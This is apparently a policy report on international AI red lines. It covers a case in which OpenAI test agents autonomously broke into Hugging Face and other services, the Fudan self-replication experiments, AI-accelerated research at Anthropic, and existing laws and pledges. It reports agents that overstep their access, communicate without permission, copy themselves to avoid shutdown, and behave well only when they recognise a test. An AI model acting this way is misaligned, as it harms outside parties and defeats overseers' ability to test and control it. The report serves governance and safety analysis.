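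Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day the company connected it to the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data.

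The accounts agree on the main events, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the company's full account. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with it limited them to examining the agents' behaviour. They did not assess the full extent of the intrusion or check OpenAI's report.

During the same tests, an agent also took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, but said in late July 2026 that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. AISI had counted nineteen unsanctioned actions in its own tests, so OpenAI's security failures cannot fully explain such behavior.

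### Whether the agents crossed the Beijing line

The Beijing line, from IDAIS, rules out any system that can attack autonomously and cause serious financial losses or "equivalent harm". OpenAI's agents clearly carried out a cyberattack, and there is a strong case for calling it autonomous. The attack happened because OpenAI's staff had switched off safeguards and told the models to hack something as a test, but nobody chose the target or directed the steps. OpenAI itself calls the incident evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

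It is less clear that the harm was serious. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its systems, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, but its disclosure does not include the cost. Theft of private data could count as "equivalent harm", but the known theft was limited.

However, the line restricts what a system is able to do, so the actual loss does not determine whether the agents crossed it. The agents gained wide access to a company's internal systems while looking for test answers. With the same access, an agent trying to destroy data or extort a ransom could probably have caused a serious loss. On this reading, the agents crossed the line, and would have done so even if Hugging Face had stopped them sooner. OpenAI could still object that access is not damage and that nobody has shown the agents could have finished a destructive attack. A tested threshold based on access, such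 as full takeover of a network, would remove most of this disagreement.

The phrase "AI system" is also ambiguous, because it could mean one agent or a group of them. The attack came from hundreds of agents that shared discoveries and divided the work. A tester who examined one agent at a time might have found each below the threshold, so a test for this red line should let agents work together.

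The London delay would not have applied, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove most of the attack. The *Global Call*'s cyber example also concerns release, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. The Athens idea of banning systems capable of hidden communication is more relevant to cyberattacks than it first seemed, because the agents' first message appeared on 12 May, two months before the intrusion. Read literally, though, that ban would cover almost any agent that can write a file another agent can read. A duty to stop and investigate when agents communicate without permission would be more practical.

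### Why agreement is harder than on biological weapons

A ban on systems able to carry out serious cyberattacks would take away something governments use. Digital Watch, a website that follows digital diplomacy, reports that when UN delegates discussed a text that referred to using digital technology for "exclusively peaceful purposes", many countries asked to delete or change the phrase because states already use such technology in conflicts. It also reports that in another UN debate, China accused the United States of systematic cyberattacks on Chinese critical infrastructure.

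Each side also suspects the other's motives. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which carried the interview, also reports that Mythos alarmed both governments enough to reopen discussions about an emergency channel. This shared alarm does not make either government willing to give up its own cyber weapons.

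Defenders also need the skills that attackers use. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A strict rule on open-weight models with cyber skills might have left them without such a model.

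Hugging Face does not treat this as an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises companies to have a capable model ready before an attack. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its verified-access programme for defenders. Such programmes can reduce the burden a red line places on legitimate users, as they do in biology, but they have to work faster for cyber defence because a company under attack cannot wait a week for approval, whereas a vaccine researcher usually can.

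Attribution, or finding out who is behind an attack, is also slow. The agents first entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI discovered nine days later that its own models were responsible. That was an easy case, because OpenAI investigated and admitted responsibility. Hugging Face had been unable to tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. A hostile government would admit nothing and could blame criminals. *Insights into Cyberthreats and International Security in 2025* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that the line between criminal and state-sponsored activity is increasingly blurred. If nobody can show which country an attack came from, other states cannot punish that country for breaching a red line.

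### Narrower bans

Several proposals respond to these difficulties with narrower bans. One approach is to ban only autonomous attacks, so that governments can still use AI in operations that a person directs. *Cyber red flags*, a paper from the German think tank interface, points in this direction by listing loss of operational control among seven signs that a state's cyber operation has become irresponsible. The commentators at Lawfare doubt that the people who plan cyber operations care about such norms, but accept that governments care about political costs and retaliation. On that view, a ban on runaway attacks has some chance of success, because a government whose agent attacks the wrong country may face retaliation for an attack it never wanted.

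A ban on cyberattacks that AI systems carry out without human direction would have to define human direction. An officer in one government might approve each intrusion, while an officer in another might approve a month-long campaign and leave an AI agent to choose hundreds of targets. Both governments could claim that a human directed the attacks.

Another option is to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace, which the General Assembly later endorsed. Under one of these norms, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure in violation of its obligations under international law. Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) stresses that the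 norms are voluntary and non-binding. The next group of experts failed to agree on a final report in 2017, in particular because its members disagreed about how states may respond to cyberattacks.

The norm works reasonably well for attacks that a state orders but poorly for attacks that an AI agent starts unprompted, because when a company loses control of an agent, its government has neither intended the damage nor knowingly supported it. An AI red line could fill this gap by making each state responsible for preventing unprompted attacks from its territory, regardless of intent.

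Governments also have a place to negotiate one. The UN's new Global Mechanism on cybersecurity began work in 2026, and a delegate at its first session expected its specialist groups to meet in December, according to the United Nations transcript. In July, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) called for global standards for testing the risks of large AI models and proposed that no country should sabotage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means. Its list of critical infrastructure includes the defence industry as well as energy, transport and finance. The United States is unlikely to promise never to sabotage China's weapons programmes, so the parties would have to agree on a shorter list.

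The narrowest option protects the systems that governments use to command nuclear weapons. Two participants in a long-running US-China dialogue proposed versions of this in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings, an American think tank, published in September 2026. They are Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai.

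Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* explains that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. Under her proposal, a president could still order an attack on these targets.

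In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang calls for red lines that stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. He wants both countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy. He says researchers need to study actual military uses of AI before they can define it in practice.

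Both proposals go further than the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singaporean research school RSIS, points out that the two presidents referred only to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They did not address other uses of AI in nuclear command systems, or cyberattacks on those systems.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government can tell the other that an attack was accidental or unauthorised. The American scholar Carla Freeman, cited in The Straits Times, has doubts about the existing military hotline. Chinese officials did not answer it during the balloon incident of February 2023, and she expects Beijing might take days to agree on a response. The red line could also discourage honest calls, because a government that reports a forbidden unprompted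 attack admits a breach. An agreement should therefore treat prompt notification much more leniently than concealment.

A ban limited to nuclear command systems would not have protected Hugging Face, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a person had authorised a particular attack. The ban could still prevent the worst outcome, a nuclear exchange that begins with a software error. When the two scholars' proposals appeared, neither government had publicly endorsed them, but the two countries have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

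### Cyberattacks as a first candidate

A general ban on AI systems able to carry out serious cyberattacks fits the criteria for a first agreement poorly, mainly because existing norms are voluntary and powerful states would have to give up tools they value. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, so a ban might also put a leading American developer in breach as soon as it took effect.

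A rule on testing and containment has better prospects, because intelligence agencies could keep their tools and testers can safely repeat a simulated attack hundreds of times if the simulation is properly isolated. The two countries also face some common threats from non-state actors. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre that runs the Chinese side of the dialogue, considers misuse by these actors, including AI-enabled cyber risks, the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

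Attacks that AI systems launch unprompted are the best subject for an outright ban, because no government gains from an attack it did not order and cannot direct. The United States and China could first ban such attacks on nuclear command systems, then extend the ban to an agreed list of civilian infrastructure. Even this may be too ambitious for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that agreeing on red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations is more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase of talks.

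The rule on testing would need to take effect before a developer starts its own dangerous tests. For a model above an agreed cyber threshold, the developer would have to isolate the agents, watch for unauthorised communication, stop the test if it detects any, and warn anyone whose systems the agents reach. OpenAI has already promised stronger isolation and monitoring, so an agreement would mainly require the same of its competitors.

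## Loss of control: self-replication, self-improvement and deception

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on its own computers. The proposed red lines on loss of control are meant for systems that their operators might no longer be able to stop.

The Beijing list includes self-replication, self-improvement, power seeking and deception. Each makes it harder for people to correct a system that has gone wrong, even if it hurts no one directly. A model can be copied like any other file, and shutting down one copy achieves little if others are running elsewhere. All AI laboratories work on improving models, but a system that improves itself quickly could go through several generations before anyone has finished testing the first. Money, computing power and access to accounts help with almost any goal, so a system that gathers more of them than its task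 requires may become hard to stop. Operators cannot respond to a danger that a deceptive system has hidden from them.

These red lines therefore serve as warnings as well as prohibitions. A laboratory that sees a system cross one may still have time to act, whereas a breach of a ban on the eventual catastrophe would come too late to help. In Beijing, IDAIS scientists wanted tests for the lines to be ready before there was "a meaningful risk of them being crossed". Nine months later, researchers in Shanghai claimed that two AI systems had already crossed one of the lines.

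### The Fudan experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, four researchers at Fudan University (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. Both models were smaller and weaker than the leading models of the time. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself and then left it alone, counting a trial as a success if the agent produced a separate, working copy of itself. The agent built on Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and the one built on Alibaba's in 90%. The agents could also use this ability to avoid being shut down, or to start a chain of copies. The researchers warned that this could lead to an uncontrolled population of AI systems.

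Earlier evaluations, which mostly tested separate parts of the task, had found that leading models could not replicate themselves. Their authors blamed the failures on weak planning, creativity, problem-solving and persistence. A follow-up from Fudan, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argues that nobody before its authors had tested the task from beginning to end. It reports that 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves.

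The main objection to the Fudan experiments is that the task was too easy. Anyone can download an open-weight model and copy it, and the agents were already running on machines that held their own parameters. The agents did not have to steal anything, pay for a computer or hide from a security team. They also copied themselves because the researchers had told them to, so the main result shows that they could do it, but little about what an agent would do without instructions.

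Another objection is that the researchers supplied the software that let the models run commands, which might count as human assistance. This objection is weaker because nearly every AI agent has such software.

On a literal reading, the agents probably crossed the Beijing line, which forbids any system able to copy itself without human approval and assistance. But copying themselves was much like installing a program, which any competent agent can now do. Weak models had crossed the line by 2024, so it is too broad to enforce. The copies worth worrying about are those that the operator cannot find or shut down.

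### Success in a test and survival outside it

Success rates in AISI's controlled tests of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. These tests cover a longer period than the Fudan experiments and are better evidence of a trend, but the results do not mean that a leading model would have a 60% chance of surviving on the internet.

To survive outside a protected data centre, a model would have to get its parameters out, find computers powerful enough to run them, pay for those computers, avoid detection, and move again whenever somebody shut it down. If each of these five steps had an independent 60% chance of success, an attempt would succeed about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Real defences could make this chance much lower, since a data centre's operators may notice a very large file leaving and a cloud company will notice an unpaid bill.

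Even if each attempt had only an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because defenders learn from early failures, but the number of agents running at once matters as much as the success rate of each. Agents have also already taken some of the steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to enter accounts on outside services.

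El Cronista's *UN*, a report from a conference held during the General Assembly in September 2026, says that Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI believed AI systems had already shown a capacity for self-replication and deception. They attributed the absence of a major catastrophe to chance or to the systems' very specific goals. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect that more capable systems will also avoid one.

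An enforceable test would therefore have to include the difficult steps. Testers could put a model on an isolated network that imitates a data centre and several cloud companies, with security measures in place, and count how often a copy of the model is still running a week later.

### What counts as self-improvement

Self-improvement is much harder to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a loop in which a system makes itself meaningfully more capable and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. According to Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'*, some AI companies apply the term to any feedback from AI that helps improve a model, while others apply it only to AI that does the work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the same article that researchers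 have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Under the broadest definition, leading laboratories therefore crossed the red line for self-improvement long ago.

Anthropic has published more figures on this than most developers. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* recounts that in June 2026 the company reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, but said of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." By September the share was over 90%, and the average engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. People were still directing the development of new models.

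The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of who is doing the research, because an engineer can make all the important decisions and have a machine write the code. In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need outside confirmation. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

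That second finding matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to achieve two years of progress in one. This threshold is quantitative, unlike "self-improvement", but the events of the following two months show how much difficulty remains.

### Whether the pace has doubled

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez puts METR's best guess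 for AI's share at about 80% and its range for the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3.

The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI. A pace of 1.9 times the earlier level is an increase of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7. By this rough calculation, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is below the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's 95% range and 2.4 at the top, so it is unclear from these data whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

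In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic had denied in August. On 9 November, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) observes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall progress. A treaty would have to specify which of these its threshold applies to.

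Measurement delays are a problem for any red line on the pace of AI progress. Anthropic warned investors that its measurements lag behind events, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened. Outsiders would find it even harder to recognise, because some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only public models could still argue that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. An agreement that covered only released models would therefore miss much of the acceleration it was meant to detect.

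Staff surveys can't reliably show how much AI speeds up research. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet overall progress had only about doubled. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or AI may save time on work that isn't what limits research. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

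Other governments could not easily repeat METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the findings harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is good and would apply equally to an international inspector's published report.

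### When human approval would run out

A threshold for pace and the Beijing line address different dangers. If people approved every decision, a laboratory could double its pace without necessarily breaching the Beijing line. A system that improves itself with nobody involved would breach the line even if it improved too slowly to come near the threshold.

The Beijing line concerns ability, so a laboratory would breach it once its system could produce a better successor without the engineers, even if they still approved every step. Approval records would not show when this happened. Testers would have to remove the engineers and see whether the system still produced a better successor, which is what the line is supposed to prevent.

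A rule about conduct would be easier to apply. It could require a named person to authorise every training run above a certain size, after seeing test results for the system that will carry it out. Any run without that authorisation would clearly breach the rule.

But a person can sign off on code without having read it. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now contributes 45 times as many. Reading all 4,500 lines at ten seconds each would take twelve and a half hours. The engineer will either read a sample or let another AI system check the code, and in both cases "explicit human approval" becomes approval of a summary. This may be acceptable for routine code, but much less so if the same system wrote the code, ran the tests and drafted the summary. The rule should therefore require that the approver can explain what will change in the new model and has the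 authority to refuse. Auditors could check this by interviewing a few approvers.

Two leading developers already accept something like a limit on fully autonomous self-improvement. In September 2026 OpenAI said that such self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". Anthropic told investors that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of leading models safely without meaningful human oversight. These positions do not cover anything short of full autonomy, including the acceleration that METR measured while human researchers were still in control.

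### What AI researchers think of a red line

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers for their views in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would speed up every other danger, and many also feared that regulators and the public would fall behind.

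Participants in the study were divided on whether red lines would help. The study defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments, so some participants had doubts even about a measure well short of a ban.

Participants thought that "autonomous self-improvement" was too abstract to measure and that a precise benchmark score would over time stop reflecting the real danger. One pointed out that ordinary software tools already improve code automatically, so it is unclear where AI improving AI begins. Participants suggested visible warning signs, such as an AI system training a small model of 7 billion parameters with almost no help. A test of this could be run safely, and would show that the system can combine the steps needed to train a model, but not that it can build one as capable as itself.

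Verification also worried them. One researcher at a leading company called it "a nightmare", and others thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable level of surveillance. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. If they are right, inspectors would have to go inside the companies to see anything useful.

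The objection on timing is that a red line blocks useful work if drawn too early and does nothing if drawn too late. One participant expected that automated AI research might arrive and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", which would make a fixed threshold look silly. Sceptics often preferred transparency rules, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, and almost all participants favoured some measure of this kind.

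The study is a useful guide to the arguments but a poor measure of opinion. The researchers invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to be interviewed. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured, which may have changed some views about timing.

Still, the interviews are a useful check on campaigners' claims. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) asserts that experts agree the rush to self-improvement will rapidly create systems nobody can control. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Most of the researchers were worried, but they did not agree on what will happen.

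### The September 2026 statement

On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society published a joint appeal titled "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement". All three had supported the *Global Call*. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the appeal.

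AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit self-improvement "until it can be done safely". It objects mainly to companies setting, measuring and judging their own limits. It proposes that governments use those limits as the starting point for a common threshold that independent bodies verify. An authority with legal powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally. Auditors would choose what to examine and could publish what they find.

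This answers some of the interviewees' objections. Starting from the companies' own thresholds avoids a long argument over what "self-improvement" means, although those thresholds also differ. Covering internal use brings in the systems that outsiders never see. The sceptics already wanted much of the rest, since auditors with real access provide transparency with or without a red line.

The appeal leaves the timing open. It contains no threshold and no test for "safely", so a government could claim the condition was met whenever that suited its own developers. It is also unclear what "limit" would require of a company like Anthropic, whose staff remain in charge while AI does more and more of the work. The signatories asked governments to open negotiations on these points, which is probably as much as a short public appeal can do.

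### Tests that a system can recognise

Tests for deception and power seeking can mislead because an AI system that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. Most product tests do not have this weakness, since a bridge, for example, can carry the same weight whether or not an engineer is watching.

In an invented example, 10 of every 100 models tend to seek power, and a test catches 9 of those 10 when they behave as usual. All 90 harmless models pass. Only 1 of the 91 models that pass is dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose that the power-seeking models detect the test half the time and behave well when they do. The test catches 4 or 5 of them, and about 1 in 17 of the models that pass is dangerous. If they always detect the test, all 100 models pass and 10 of them are dangerous, so a pass is no evidence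 that a model is safe.

Repeating a test, the usual remedy for measurement error, does not help much when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many trials, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next if the same people built it in the same way. A failed test is still informative, because a model that seeks power while it is being watched is unlikely to do so less in private. Only passes become less reliable, and a developer needs a pass before release.

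Fine-tuning and better tools can help testers draw out an ability that a model hides, but no similar method exists for a tendency. Testers can make their scenarios look more like real work and examine records of what the system did in ordinary use. Neither gives certainty, and such records exist only once people are using the system.

An agreement should therefore not let a developer rely only on a model's good behaviour in tests. If the model may be able to recognise tests, the developer should also have to show that its safeguards, such as limits on which computers the model can reach, would hold even if the model tried to get round them.

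### Self-replication as the first candidate

Loss of control scores well on severity and shared interest but has no existing treaty to build on. Self-replication is the best place to begin, because testers can identify and measure it more easily than self-improvement, power seeking or deception. Few honest businesses need an AI system that copies itself without permission, though intelligence agencies may want a program that spreads by itself through an enemy's network. The red line could forbid anyone to run a system that can escape to computers its operator does not control, unless the developer has contained it and an outside tester has checked the containment. It should not forbid the mere ability to copy files, which the Fudan agents already had. This rule would still leave a gap for open-weight models.

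Self-improvement may be the greater danger, but it is a poor subject for an early ban. Its definition is unsettled, the best evidence is secret, and the countries with the leading laboratories would give up the most. Countries may also differ in their interest in a ban. A Chinese professor in the interview study said that people in China mostly consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and a government that shares this view might see a proposed limit as an American attempt to slow its companies. States could start by requiring developers to report how far they have automated their research, and by requiring a named person to authorise each large training run. Neither measure would stop the acceleration, but governments would learn about it sooner than they did in 2026.

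Power seeking and deception are the least suitable behaviors for red lines of their own. The word "unduly" in a ban on unduly seeking power has no agreed meaning, and a system that is good at deceiving its testers is the most likely to pass a test for deception. Both behaviors belong in the testing rules for the other red lines, as reasons to distrust a good result.

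## What governments have agreed so far

States have not agreed on a red line for any of the three threats. Their agreements since 2023 range from laws that carry large fines to an understanding that one minister described on television. Regulators and courts can enforce a law. A signed declaration is only a political commitment, so a government that breaks it loses some reputation and goodwill. The same is true of a company that breaks a pledge to a government. A spoken understanding is weaker still, because the parties can later disagree about what they said.

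### Binding rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans certain practices, including manipulation that causes significant harm, social scoring, collecting facial images in bulk from the internet to build recognition databases and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Authorities can fine a company that breaks one of these bans up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

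These bans are red lines backed by penalties, but they concern how AI is used, and none is aimed at weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. Schwab and colleagues observe that eight of them fit none of the six domains raised in the workshops of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The Act also exempts systems that companies sell exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

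The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer to addressing the three threats. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold of 10^25 operations normally has to test it adversarially, reduce any systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office can also evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of turnover or require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

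Neither the Act nor its code of practice sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Schwab and colleagues point out that the rules also do not require an outside evaluator. The Act requires incidents involving a general-purpose model to be reported "without undue delay" but gives no number of days, and Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can breach a duty with no stated period. That is slightly too strong, since a court would surely find a six-month delay undue, but a regulator might struggle to punish a two-week one.

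The rules apply to models that a developer places on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. It is also uncertain whether the EU will use its powers. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and points out that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the Act.

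In the study by Schwab and colleagues, South Korea is the only other jurisdiction with binding duties of its own for developers of general-purpose models. Its law also uses a compute threshold but does not mention any catastrophic danger. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the law requires developers to evaluate their models. They state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, but in their detailed findings they count one article of the Korean law as a binding evaluation rule for developers.

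The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is a treaty that binds any state that ratifies it, once enough others have done so. Each party must assess whether some uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law that they call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not list any forbidden uses itself, so a party that makes this assessment and decides to ban nothing has complied.

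The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Governments can apply its principles directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. Parties report to one another on what they have done, but the convention sets no penalty for doing little. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped negotiate it. According to Schwab and colleagues, five were Latin American, and none came from Africa or the Asian mainland east of Pakistan, which means China did not take part. The convention could be a useful framework for later bans on particular uses, but it does almost nothing about dangerous capabilities.

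### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

Treaties often generalise rules that several countries already have. Schwab and colleagues therefore asked whether an international agreement on red lines could be based on existing national rules, and concluded that it largely could not.

Researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills in the original text, and outside experts checked for missing documents. An AI model helped extract much of the material. Only 22% of the provisions they recorded on all subjects, from risk assessment to incident reporting, are in binding law. Most of the 127 prohibitions they recorded concern how AI is used, and none includes a capability threshold.

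The prohibitions are most common where a country already had suitable law, such as criminal law or online safety rules. Few cover the most severe dangers. Only one of the 127 concerns AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because the study excludes defence law and statutes not specific to general-purpose AI, such as ordinary laws against hacking or making nerve agents. But those ordinary laws punish people who misuse a model and don't restrict the model itself.

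Of the 24 capability bans, ten are from the United Arab Emirates, six from Australia and three from India. Rules in these countries mostly use the word "should", which makes them advice rather than obligations. By contrast, 28 of the EU's 29 prohibitions and 12 of Brazil's 14 use binding language, although several of Brazil's are in a bill that has not passed.

Governments also describe the same danger differently, as their positions on loss of control show. Under Emirati ethics documents, AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales limits self-replication and expects a working off switch. India wants a person to approve critical actions. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer should not proceed if the developer finds the risk unacceptable. An agent that copies itself to a second server with an engineer's permission might break the rule in New South Wales, comply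 with the one in India and fall outside the Emirati one. Under the EU's code, whether the developer could proceed would depend on its own risk threshold.

Only about eight of the 127 prohibitions name a monitor other than the regulated party. None of the nine dedicated AI regulators in the study, including the EU's AI Office, has a stated duty to watch for breaches of a prohibition. Tests are also poorly defined. Studies of human uplift, which a red line on weapons would need, appear in only two documents, the EU's code and a description of the British AI Security Institute's methods.

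Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of these gaps on their own, before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. This seems right for incident reporting and independent monitoring, but is less clear for thresholds, because a small country that set a strict threshold alone might not get the model.

### The Seoul pledges and what later summits did with them

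Outside the EU, governments have relied mostly on declarations and voluntary codes. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code for companies, the Hiroshima Process. Schwab and colleagues consider it the first multilateral instrument to single out AI systems by how advanced they are rather than by how people use them.

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain. The declaration set no thresholds, but Computer Weekly reported that the signatories recognised "substantial risks" from intentional misuse and from unintended issues of control. China's vice-minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that AI should always remain "under human control", according to Courthouse News.

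At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to define the threshold at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that threshold.

By pledging to stop development, the companies accepted a heavier consequence than any government has in a declaration on AI. But each company sets its own threshold, chooses how to test for it and judges whether a model has reached it. One company could call the risk intolerable when a model helps five more novices in every hundred succeed, another could set the figure at fifty, and both would be keeping the pledge. The pledge also has no penalty for a company that raises its threshold just before reaching it.

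Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement in Seoul that could have narrowed these differences. They identified severe risks from models that could help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight, for example by copying themselves without permission. They intended to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for severe risk, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement.

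Governments never agreed on such thresholds. At the Paris summit of February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign it, and Britain complained that it did too little to address national security and global governance. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 concentrated on access to AI and its economic benefits. Like the Paris statement, its declaration was voluntary and contained no thresholds. Each host had good reasons for its agenda, particularly India, since many countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its risks. But the change of agenda left governments without a meeting at which to finish the task ministers had taken on in Seoul.

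### Washington, Beijing and military decisions

The United States and China have come closest to an agreed red line on nuclear weapons, a subject that the summits avoided. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

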